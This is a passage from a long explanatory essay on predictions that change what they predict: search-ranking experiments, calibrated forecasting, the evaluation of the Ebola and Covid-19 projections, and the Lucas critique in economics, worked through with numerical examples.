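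The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results on each participant's screen. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap the first result with the second or third, or add advertisements or shopping boxes. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches during their ordinary browsing.

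On Google, the first result lost 42% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved it down two. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66%, averaged over searches for which Google normally shows them. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but participants made too few Bing searches for a precise estimate. Because the extension rearranged the results at random, differences in their quality can't explain the losses.

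Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply these figures to the competition case with a rough calculation for a rival shopping site. They assume that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come from Google, that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results, and that the effect for the second result is a fifth smaller than the 66% for the first. Using the smaller effect for both results, Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's visitors from search engines. They call this a conservative lower bound, but only the 66% comes from the experiment. The other three factors are assumptions, and the result would be much lower for a site that rarely appears near the top.

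The experiment is strong evidence that position affects clicks. It is weaker evidence about the public at large, given the number of participants. It is also weaker evidence about the effects of lasting changes, because the arrangement varied from one search to the next, so participants had no chance to notice that Google had become worse and respond by scrolling further or switching to another search engine.

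### Accurate on average and still worthless

The retraining theorem requires people's reactions to be gradual, but many institutions react abruptly, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. Perdomo drops this requirement in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He looks for predictors that are calibrated, meaning that, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. He proves that such a predictor can always be found efficiently if each person's outcome depends only on their own characteristics and the prediction made about them. The navigation service does not meet this condition, because each driver's trip also depends on what other drivers were told.

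The method makes predictions one at a time and keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to similar cases. It picks the prediction that makes this total zero. If no prediction does, it predicts 0 or 1, depending on the total's sign. This prevents errors from building up in one direction, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. The final predictor randomly picks one of the rules the method used along the way. With n observations, its average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as when nobody reacts to the predictions.

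The randomness is necessary because sometimes no single forecast is right. Suppose an event's probability is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and 50.1% makes the event's probability 51% or 49.1%, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. Anyone who checked the two forecasts separately would still find an error of about one point in each. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only tests that treat nearly identical forecasts nearly alike.

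Perdomo argues that such predictors may be worthless. If an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, every forecast is calibrated, but the expected squared error of announcing p is p(1 − p). That is zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%, 0.09 for 90%, and 0.25, the largest possible value, for 50%. Perdomo's example is the event with the one-point shift, where forecasts near 50% also have an error of about 0.25, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01. He also proves that these calibrated predictors are performatively stable, so someone who retrained them would find no reason to abandon them.

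Minimising prediction error is not enough when the prediction affects the outcome. If a forecast of whether a pupil will drop out of school is self-fulfilling, announcing a 0% chance and announcing a 100% chance are equally accurate, but only the 0% forecast keeps the pupil in school. The forecaster has to decide which outcome is better and include that judgment in the loss function if the predictor is to favour that outcome.

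### What researchers have measured

Almost all of this work is theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of predictors and collecting the data that each produced. Such a study would describe only the predictors it deployed, so its results would be of little use to anyone who later changed the type of model. It could also be very expensive or unethical, and it could be slow because borrowers, for example, may take years to adjust their finances. Most experiments therefore combine real data, such as loan records, with an invented rule for how people react. They can show that an algorithm works if people follow the rule, but they provide no evidence that people do. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, likewise found that researchers had tested many proposed solutions only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

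A prediction's effect is easier to measure when the prediction can change the outcome but not the characteristics it is based on. A pupil's past marks, for example, stay the same whatever a school predicts about him. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an evaluation of a system that warns schools across Wisconsin about pupils who may drop out. If the warnings work, a pupil with a high risk score should be less likely to drop out than his record alone would suggest. To test this, researchers treat the score as another variable alongside the pupil's record and estimate its effect on the outcome.

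Even this can fail if a single fixed formula produced all the scores. Pupils with the same record then always have the same score, so the data may not show whether the record or the score affected the outcome. Researchers can separate the two effects if the system included some randomness, or if it sorted pupils into a few categories, so that pupils with nearly identical records sometimes received different warnings. They also need the original scores, which an institution may not have kept.

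## Judging epidemic forecasts that change the epidemic

A school system that warns about thousands of pupils can compare similar pupils who received different warnings. An epidemic forecaster usually makes one set of projections for a whole country and sees only one epidemic. If she projects a huge number of deaths, and people then take precautions and few die, her projection may have been sound and the precautions may have worked, or the disease may never have been as dangerous as she thought.

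Suppose one model projects 500,000 deaths without precautions and another projects 100,000, but both project about 20,000 if people stay at home. People stay at home, and 20,000 die. The death count fits both models equally well, because their projections differ only for the case without precautions, which didn't happen.

### Two projections that did not come true

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. The paper used a spreadsheet model that tracked people from infection through incubation and illness to recovery or death. In the model, patients at home without effective isolation infected the most people, partly through unsafe burials. Reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every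 20 days. The paper projected that if nobody stepped up the response or changed their behaviour, the two countries would have about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. Many cases went unreported, so the researchers also gave figures multiplied by 2.5, which made the January total 1.4 million.

The January figure depends on cases doubling about six times in the sixteen weeks after September, so it is very sensitive to the doubling time. If cases had doubled every 25 days over those weeks, the total would have been only about 180,000. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that people might spontaneously change how they buried the dead or cared for the sick, and that it might be wiser to project no more than three months ahead, but their January figure went almost five months beyond their data. They also projected that the epidemic would be nearly over by the same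 date if 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December.

By 31 October Liberia had reported 6,525 cases, compared with a projection of about 23,000. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases, about a seventh of the difference. Other kinds of care, safer burials and less contact with the sick could explain the rest, but so could an error in the projection. Their estimate cannot rule out such an error because it came from the same model. Some independent evidence of a real change comes from *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, which fitted a simulation to official case counts and found that contact networks thinned by about 19% between the early and late parts of the epidemic. In Liberia, each patient infected fewer than one other person on average after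 mid-October. The simulation did not separate the effects of official measures from those of people's own reactions.

*Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's work, describes the projection as key to making the international response faster and larger. But the CDC was assessing its own work, and when Meltzer and colleagues published the projection, they mentioned new commitments that the US government and international organisations had already made. Publication could not have prompted those commitments, although officials may have seen the results earlier.

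The other case is Imperial College London's Report 9 on Covid-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, released on 16 March 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated individuals meeting at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that, with no controls and no change in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They called this scenario unlikely because they expected people to take precautions even without orders.

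They also projected that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart would roughly halve British deaths. If officials imposed stricter measures whenever intensive care cases passed a threshold, the projected toll was between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years, depending on the measures, the threshold and how infectious the virus was. The British government adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. By January 2022 the UK had recorded just over 150,000 deaths, which was less than a third of the 510,000 but more than in any of the stricter scenarios. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the government relaxed and reimposed measures on its own schedule, more infectious variants appeared, and vaccines arrived.

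Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, point out that the figure of 510,000 was a conditional forecast whose conditions never arose, not a self-defeating prediction. Critics nevertheless compared it with the actual deaths and called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that this criticism may have made the government more reluctant to order the second lockdown that its advisers were calling for in autumn 2020. If so, the success of the spring measures made the next projections less persuasive.

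The forecasts for each policy are harder to judge, because people may have reacted to the forecasts themselves as well as to the policy. Report 9 assumed, for example, that general social distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. Another team later found that the effectiveness of distancing was one of the three assumptions that most influenced the results. People who had seen frightening projections may have kept their distance more strictly, so publishing the report could have changed the number it assumed. Van Basshuysen and colleagues admit that this effect on individuals is more speculative than the effect on policy.

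### Infection models in which people react

The standard infection model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered or dead. If S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population and β is the rate of transmission, new infections occur at the rate βSI. Infections stop growing only when so many people are immune that each patient infects just one other. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, changed this so that people cut their contacts as deaths rise:

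new infections = βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)^k)

Here δ is the current number of deaths per day, δc is the number at which precautions halve transmission, and k measures how sharply people react around that level. If people ignore deaths, δc is effectively infinite and the formula reduces to the standard one.

Patients stop being infectious at a rate γ, so infections level off when new infections equal γI. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible and S is close to 1. Let R₀ = β/γ be the number of people whom one patient infects before anybody reacts. Infections then level off when 1 + (δ/δc)^k = R₀, which gives

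δ = δc (R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

In a population of 10 million with R₀ = 3, k = 2 and δc = 50 deaths a day, deaths level off at about 71 a day. If they rise above that, people take more care and infections fall, and if they drop below it, people relax and infections rise. If 1% of infections are fatal, 71 deaths a day correspond to about 7,100 infections a day. At that rate, it would take more than two and a half years to infect two-thirds of the population, the share that must be immune for infections to stop growing without precautions. In the standard model, about 94% of the population would be infected within months, and about 94,000 people would die.

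The formula for the plateau does not include the share of infections that are fatal. If the virus were half as deadly, twice as many people would catch it each day before deaths became frequent enough to keep others at home, and daily deaths would level off at the same number. Infectiousness also matters less than one might expect. Raising R₀ from 3 to 5 increases the plateau by only 41% in this example, while doubling δc doubles it. A forecaster who knew everything about the virus could still be badly wrong if she misjudged how many deaths people would tolerate.

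Deaths also lag behind infections, so people who react to deaths are reacting to the epidemic as it was some weeks earlier. When Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay of one to four weeks before death to their model, deaths swung above and below the plateau, and longer stays made the swings larger. When people in the model also reacted to the total number of deaths so far, which can never fall, daily deaths dropped quickly after their peak.

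Weitz and colleagues compared the model with data from 17 American states in spring 2020. Deaths generally fell more slowly than they had risen, as in the model. But in the model people also keep cutting back on contact until deaths peak, and Google's location data showed that in most states they began moving around more before then. The researchers therefore added fatigue with staying at home and lasting precautions, such as masks, that made each contact less risky. The revised model reproduced the pattern in nearly all the states. This is only weak evidence for fatigue, because they added it after seeing the data. People may instead have been reacting to the number of new cases, which usually peaks before deaths do.

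People in this model react to deaths, not to forecasts. A forecast of many deaths could have a similar effect. Van Basshuysen and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell whether people are reacting to deaths or to forecasts, since news reports contain both.

These reactions also affect which policy is best. A paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) considered what would happen if the government let the virus spread slowly and people cut their contacts once intensive care was full. Each patient might then infect about one other, so the epidemic would continue until a vaccine arrived and hospitals would have no chance to recover. Far more people would die than under strict control, with no compensating advantage. By October 2020, a UK government paper (2020) described a possible long, flat plateau with many infections. In one of its examples, reduced contact accounted for over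 90% of the control of the virus and immunity for less than 10%.

### How much people changed without orders

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate voluntary caution from legal restrictions in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020). They used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses in 110 industries. Within each commuting area, they compared businesses across county or state borders when only one side was under a stay-at-home order. Customers on both sides faced much the same local epidemic, so the economists could attribute a difference in visits to the order.

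Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. People had begun staying away before the orders took effect, and they stayed away more in counties with more Covid deaths. Those who still went out shifted from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

This is good evidence that most of the fall in shopping would have happened without the orders. It is weaker evidence about infections, because an order might also stop parties or keep offices closed. If an order on one side of a border also alarmed people on the other side, the comparison understates its effect. Phone records cannot show whether people were frightened by a projection, by local deaths or by what their neighbours were doing.

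Voluntary caution makes it harder to work out what a policy achieved. An Imperial College team estimated that lockdowns and other measures in Europe had prevented about 3.1 million deaths (Wighton, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*). Weitz and colleagues object that the analysis did not account for people changing their behaviour voluntarily. If many people would have stayed at home anyway, their caution rather than the policies saved some of those 3.1 million lives.

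### Ways to test a projection

Scoring forecasts only over short periods can limit the problem. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid project that forecast only a short time ahead so that unforeseen policy changes would have little time to affect the results. Infections take two or three weeks to show up in hospital figures, so next week's admissions mostly reflect infections that have already happened. The CDC's Ebola model did well over a similarly short period. Using data up to late August, it forecast 2,618 cases in Liberia for 9 September and 1,505 in Sierra Leone for 13 September. The reported numbers were 2,407 and 1,620. But extending the recent trend would probably have come about as close, and accuracy over two weeks in September was a poor guide to accuracy in January.

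For longer periods, researchers can score a projection only where its assumptions turned out to be roughly true. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, which covers a project in which several teams projected the same scenarios three months to a year ahead. A typical round had four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less infectious variant. The researchers discarded every week after an unforeseen variant became dominant. From the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the original material. Unforeseen variants disrupted 7 of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average.

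The combined projections were useful but overconfident. Their 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. On a score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges, they did 46% better than a baseline that assumed cases would stay at their current level. They did worse than forecasts for four weeks ahead, which could use more recent data. They also identified only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

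Choosing the scenarios afterwards gives the projections an advantage, since one of four may be close to the truth by luck. If the models had the causes right, the projections should have scored best in the weeks and scenarios closest to reality, but they did so in only 57% of comparisons. The evaluators also lacked the data to check the scenarios about social distancing and other restrictions, so the method was least informative about the behaviour that makes epidemics hard to project. They suspect that the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave partly because people relaxed after a quiet early summer in 2021.

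Howerton and colleagues suggest a stricter test: rerunning an old model with the conditions that actually occurred. For Report 9, researchers would enter the real dates of the lockdowns, variants and vaccines, and see whether the model produced the real number of deaths. They would also need to enter how people behaved, based on separate evidence such as phone locations or surveys of how often people met. The test would be circular if they chose the behaviour that made the model match the deaths.

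Researchers can also check a model's parts without waiting for its conditions to arise. Report 9 assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine and that patients in critical care would stay in hospital for 16 days, and researchers can compare both numbers with records or surveys. When Weitz and colleagues made a check of this kind using location data, they found a fault in their first model that they had not found from the death figures alone.

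Comparing regions can roughly substitute for observing the epidemic that did not happen. Van Basshuysen and colleagues describe a proposal by Joseph Friedman and others to judge a model by the difference it projects between acting and not acting, instead of by its projected total for either case. Comparing places that chose different policies could show the real difference. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* (Stokes, Turner and colleagues, 2022) compared the timing and strictness of nine kinds of measure in 130 countries, while noting that people may also change their behaviour voluntarily. The effects of policy and voluntary change are hard to separate because governments are often strict where the public is frightened. Comparing places across a border within one commuting area reduces this difficulty, but it does not help to measure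 the effect of the projection itself, because people on both sides could have read it.

### Whether a model deserves credit for its effects

Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that accuracy should not be the only standard. They compare an epidemic model to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and exercises more. If he changes his habits and lives, nobody faults the doctor for being unable to prove that he would otherwise have died. In their view, a model that helped to prevent deaths has also succeeded at something, even if its accuracy is hard to establish. But they would consider such effects only when evaluating a model afterwards. They say modellers should not choose their assumptions for the effect the results will have on the public, a practice they call "wishful modelling".

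Critics quoted in *Performative Paternalism* (2025) hold that changing behaviour "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". They argue that scientists who used models this way would impose their own values on society while appearing to report neutral facts, and would take decisions away from the public and its representatives. Van Basshuysen and colleagues share much of this worry, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Some of the disagreement may also be about terminology. *Performativity Untangled* (2026) notes that scholars have used "performativity" in many different senses since the philosopher J. L. Austin coined the term.

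There is still disagreement about whether changing the world can ever be a proper purpose for a model. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, argues that it sometimes can, using the example of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs the rules of auctions and similar institutions. The example is persuasive for auctions, because they still work when bidders know exactly why an economist chose the rules. It is harder to apply to epidemics, because an exaggerated projection frightens people only while they believe it is honest, and once they learn otherwise they may ignore the next one.

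Counting a model's effects in its favour requires estimating those effects. To work out how many lives Report 9 saved, we would need to know how many people would have died if Imperial College had never published it, and nobody observed that epidemic. If the estimate comes from the same model, the more the model exaggerates the danger, the more lives it will seem to have saved.

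## The Lucas critique: why estimated relationships shift when policy changes

Report 9 relied on guesses about how people would behave under restrictions that nobody had tried. Economists advising governments around 1970 seemed to be in a better position, because they had more than twenty years of data on household spending, business investment and inflation, and their models forecast the next few quarters well. To compare two policies, they changed the tax rates or money growth in a model and left its equations unchanged.

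Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that using estimated equations to compare policies was invalid, however good the equations' forecasts were. The equations describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy rule, people's expectations and decisions change, so the old equations no longer describe their behavior.

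### A subsidy and the price of land

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a government pays landowners a yearly subsidy for each hectare, and let x(t) be the amount by which this year's subsidy exceeds its long-run average. The subsidy follows the policy rule

x(t) = ρx(t − 1) + e(t)

where e(t) is an unpredictable change that averages zero, and ρ is the share of one year's excess that carries over to the next. If ρ = 0.5 and the subsidy is $100 above average this year, landowners expect it to be $50 above average next year and $25 the year after. In general, they expect an excess of ρ^i x(t) in i years' time.

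Anyone who buys a hectare also buys the right to its subsidies. If buyers value a dollar due next year at 90 cents today, they will pay extra for the land according to the discounted sum of the subsidies they expect:

y(t) = x(t) + 0.9ρx(t) + (0.9ρ)²x(t) + … = x(t)/(1 − 0.9ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the coefficient is 1/0.55, or about 1.82, so an extra $100 of subsidy raises the price of a hectare by $182. An economist with records of subsidies and land prices would find that this relationship fits the data perfectly.

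Suppose the government announces that changes in the subsidy will last longer, with ρ = 0.9. The coefficient becomes 1/0.19, or about 5.26. An extra $100 in subsidy then adds $526 to the price, but the economist's equation still predicts $182. If the government instead made each year's subsidy independent of the last, so that ρ = 0, the coefficient would be 1 and the price would rise by only $100.

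The buyers are as patient as before, but the coefficient of 1.82 changed because it depended on both their patience and the government's policy rule. It is a reduced-form relationship, a statistical regularity estimated under one policy rule without modeling the decisions behind it. More data from the same period would only make the estimate of 1.82 more precise. A structural model separates the policy rule from the parts that should stay the same when the rule changes. An economist who knows that ρ was 0.5 can work back from 1.82 to the discount factor of 0.9, and then calculate the coefficient for any other ρ.

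The old equation remains correct for a single action under the old rule, such as an unusually generous subsidy that buyers expect to fade as usual. It may also work under a new rule until buyers notice the change. As they learn about it, the coefficient drifts from 1.82 towards 5.26. Lucas thought forecasters were already coping with this kind of drift. They made little use of data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted them by the average of their recent errors. He agreed that this produced good short-term forecasts, but forecasters could not use it to predict how the coefficients would change under a policy that had not yet begun.

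In Lucas's notation, the standard model was

y(t + 1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from data. He replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule. In the land example, λ is ρ and θ(λ) is 1/(1 − 0.9ρ). He concluded that economists could hope to compare rules that people know and understand. They could not predict the effects of an arbitrary series of unannounced decisions, because they would have no way to work out what people expected.

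### Spending, investment and inflation

Lucas applied the argument to household spending, business investment and inflation, which were central to the models of the time.

For spending, Lucas started from Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a steady share of their "permanent income", the constant income that would be worth as much as the one they expect to receive. People have to estimate it from their past income. Muth had shown that if some changes in income last and others vanish within a year, the best forecast is an average of past income that gives less weight to earlier years. Suppose each year gets 60% of the weight of the year after it, people value a dollar a year from now at 90 cents today, and they spend 90% of their permanent income. If the government promises everyone an extra $1,000 a year forever, and people believe it, they will immediately spend $900 a year more.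 But Lucas's version of the estimated equation predicts an increase of only $414 in the first year and $608 in the second, because it treats the payment like any other rise in income, which might not last.

That error fades, but Lucas showed that it would never disappear if the payment grew every year. He also argued that coefficients can shift too quickly for advisers to ignore. For example, when a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people cut their spending much less than they would for a permanent one, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once.

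Lucas's investment example was about tax credits, which let a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to think the credit is temporary, so that they will hurry to invest.

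Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and loses 15% of its value a year, and the firm's capital costs 14% a year, as in Lucas's example. Ignoring taxes on profits, a year's use costs the $100,000 price plus $14,000 for capital, minus the $85,000 the machine is still worth at the end, or $29,000. A permanent 10% tax credit lowers the price of both new and used machines by a tenth, so a year's use costs $26,100. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays $90,000 but the machine is still worth the full $85,000 afterwards, so a year's use costs $17,600 and the firm saves almost four times as much as it would under the permanent credit.

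Lucas also considered temporary credits that recur. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, he calculated that switching it on would increase the amount of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that is on every other year, the ratio was about 7. The ratios are this high partly because firms delay purchases until the next credit, so the ratios do not measure how much investment a country would gain by adopting such a scheme. Lucas also assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he acknowledged that a more realistic delay would probably make the ratio smaller. In this case the standard method underestimated the effect of government intervention, so the critique is not inherently an argument against active policy.

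The inflation example mattered most politically. The Phillips curve is the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation, but Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that it could not.

Lucas imagined producers in many separate markets, each of whom sees her own price but not the general price level. If her price rises, she cannot tell whether demand for her product has grown, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. Let p_i be her price, p the general price level and p^e the level everyone expected, all in logarithms. Her best estimate of p is

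(1 − θ)p_i + θp^e, where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. She increases production by b times the gap between her own price and this estimate, and the gap equals θ(p_i − p^e). Averaging over all the markets gives total output y in terms of its normal level y*:

y = y* + θb(p − p^e)

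Since everyone knows last year's price level, p − p^e is also the difference between actual inflation π and expected inflation π^e. The Phillips curve with expectations is therefore

y = y* + θb(π − π^e)

Inflation raises output, and so lowers unemployment, only when it is higher than people expected.

Suppose θb = 0.5 and people have long expected inflation of 2%. In the data, output is about 1% above normal in years when inflation happens to be 4%. A government might conclude that aiming for 4% would produce this extra output every year. But once people expect 4%, output returns to normal, and it takes 6% inflation to get the same gain. The slope, θb, can also change. If σ² and τ² start out equal and a more erratic policy triples σ², θ falls from a half to a quarter. Producers then attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, so a surprise of the same size raises output by only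 half as much.

Economists had tested Friedman and Phelps's claim by simulating permanently higher inflation in the large models, and all the results had contradicted it. Lucas showed that this evidence was worthless. Suppose half of any change in inflation normally carries over to the next year. An equation fitted to data from his model economy would have a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. Economists would have added these together and concluded that each extra point of inflation permanently raised output by 0.25%, although the long-run effect in his model is zero. A government can still raise output briefly by creating more inflation than people expect, and the temptation to do so causes other problems.

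### What earlier economists had seen

Lucas wrote that little in his paper was new, and the general problem had been known for decades. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo compared economic regularities to the relationship between how far a driver presses a car's accelerator and the car's top speed. Tests on a flat, dry road might measure this relationship accurately enough for driving. But the relationship doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relationship had little autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 paper by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction have far more autonomy because they hold whatever happens to the other parts.

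Haavelmo also gave an example involving policy. Let I − S be the amount by which firms' borrowing exceeds households' savings, and suppose that prices rise at the rate k(I − S). Banks protect their reserves by raising the interest rate at the rate c(I − S). Dividing one by the other gives

rate of change of prices = (k/c) × rate of change of the interest rate

In Haavelmo's model, a higher interest rate holds prices down, because firms borrow less and households save more. Someone who saw only the data might conclude the opposite, that banks push prices up by raising interest rates. The observed relationship exists only because the banks follow a particular rule, represented by c, so it is useless for predicting what would happen if they followed another. Haavelmo added that no formal test could identify the autonomous relationships. Economists had to identify them using their knowledge of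 how the economy worked, and he called this "an art".

Jacob Marschak applied the idea to policy advice in 1953. As Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues recount in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (2015), he wrote that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including any the decisions cause. But he thought that few policies would cause such changes, and that when one did, economists could work out the new structure from new data and what they knew of the old one. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) credits the Cowles Commission, the American research group that published Marschak's paper, with the idea of "policy invariant parameters", which economists need to predict the effects of an untried policy.

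Lucas explained why we should expect the structure to change whenever the policy rule does. In Haavelmo's example, the banks change their behaviour while households and firms keep following the same equations, which use current inflation to represent expected inflation. Lucas's argument implies that these equations might fail too, because people who know that the banks have a new rule may forecast inflation differently. By assuming rational expectations, he could also calculate the new equations from the new rule before any data were available, whereas Marschak's advisers would have had to wait until the policy was in force.

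### The dispute over stagflation

The critique became famous during the stagflation of the 1970s, when US inflation reached 12% in late 1974 and unemployment climbed to about 9% in 1975. Lucas had drafted his paper in April 1973, six months before the first big rise in oil prices, and it contains little about current events. Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), tied the critique to these events more openly. They pointed out that models of the late 1960s had predicted that the United States could sustain 4% unemployment with 4% inflation. According to those models, the inflationary policies of the 1970s should have produced the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s, but average unemployment was the highest since the 1930s. Lucas and Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale", though they did not blame the models for the government's erratic policies.

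The economists who built those models were mostly Keynesians, who thought governments should use spending, taxes and interest rates to steady the economy. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (2019), Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues found that these economists accepted the critique's logic, tested whether it explained the 1970s, and mostly concluded that it did not. Many later accounts suggest instead that the Keynesians had no answer.

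Alan Blinder examined how American inflation depended on its own past values, which the models used to represent expectations. If people had started to forecast inflation differently, the coefficients should have shifted, but he found no significant change between 1955 and 1987. Robert Gordon and Stephen King found that the Federal Reserve's rule for money growth had changed in 1967 without a matching break in their inflation equation. Olivier Blanchard studied the period after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker publicly switched to targets for the money supply. He found that the Phillips curve in one leading model hardly moved before 1982, but the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift, as Lucas would have predicted. This may be because bond traders pay closer attention to the central bank than most firms and workers do.

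Bennett McCallum objected that people might not have believed Volcker. If they expected the old policy to return, they had no reason to behave differently, and stable coefficients would be consistent with the critique. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the critique very hard to refute unless somebody measures what people believed. Blanchard noted another possibility, that expectations had little effect on inflation.

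The Keynesians said their models had failed because they left out food and energy. Lawrence Klein showed that his model produced rising inflation and rising unemployment together if he added a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein used another large model to test seven possible causes of the trouble between 1969 and 1974, including changes in monetary policy and price controls. Only the rise in energy prices reproduced the combination of higher inflation and higher unemployment. His simulation is good evidence that oil mattered but weaker evidence against Lucas, because a model whose coefficients stay fixed when policy changes cannot produce the kind of shift Lucas described.

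The two explanations are compatible. Oil prices cannot account for the rise in inflation during the late 1960s, and a shift in expectations does not by itself explain why things became so much worse in 1974. Stanley Fischer, another of the critics, agreed that the older Phillips curves had needed a term for expected inflation. Some of the large models added one in the early 1970s. The remaining disagreement was about whether the way people formed expectations had also changed enough to matter.

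### A possibility and its size

Lucas showed that an equation can fit the data perfectly under one policy rule and be badly wrong under another, so a good fit is not enough to justify using an equation to choose between rules. His argument does not establish how wrong a particular equation will be.

The land example shows how much the error can vary. When ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the coefficient almost triples. When ρ rises only to 0.55, the coefficient goes from 1.82 to 1.98, an error that could easily be smaller than other errors in a real estimate. If buyers were so impatient that they valued next year's dollar at 20 cents, even the change from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the coefficient by only about a tenth, from 1.11 to 1.22. The error would also be small if few buyers noticed the new rule. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud thought this was common, because he believed people take account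 of a policy change only when it affects them directly. He said Lucas's examples "showed no more than a possibility".

Lucas did not measure his figure of 4.5 for the tax credit but calculated it from a simplified model in which firms know the odds that the credit will return. He and Sargent accepted that whether a given model would still hold after a change of policy was an empirical question, but they disagreed with their critics about how much evidence already existed. When Fischer complained that nobody had demonstrated the critique's practical importance, Lucas wrote to him in November 1981 that there was "a mountain of evidence". Fischer replied that the mountain consisted of "examples, not empirical demonstrations".

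## Attempts to build models that survive a change of policy

Lucas showed that an equation can fail when the policy rule changes, so a model that survives the change has to rely on something that stays the same. Structural models rely on preferences and technology. Economists who trust these models less have either analyzed only policies close to past ones or calculated a new rule's effects from how people reacted to earlier policy surprises. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on economic data and used language models to simulate workers.

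### Solving for people's decisions again

An economist with a structural model predicts the effects of a new policy rule by putting the rule into the model and working out what people would do if they knew about it. Under rational expectations, this means finding a fixed point.

Suppose, for example, that lenders demand an interest rate equal to the real return they could earn elsewhere plus the inflation they expect next year. The central bank sets the interest rate at φ times current inflation. Let r be the real return, π inflation and π^e expected inflation, each as a difference from its normal level. The rate the central bank sets must equal the rate lenders demand:

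φπ = π^e + r

Suppose also that half of any change in r carries over to the next year. The economist guesses that inflation is always A times r, where A is a number she has yet to find. People who know this expect inflation of 0.5Ar next year. Substituting gives φAr = 0.5Ar + r, so

A = 1/(φ − 0.5)

When φ is 1.5, A is 1. If the central bank raises φ to 2.5, A falls to 0.5, and a change in the real return moves inflation half as much as before. If the economist assumed that people would still expect inflation of 0.5r, as they did under the old rule, she would predict inflation of 0.6r, a fifth too high.

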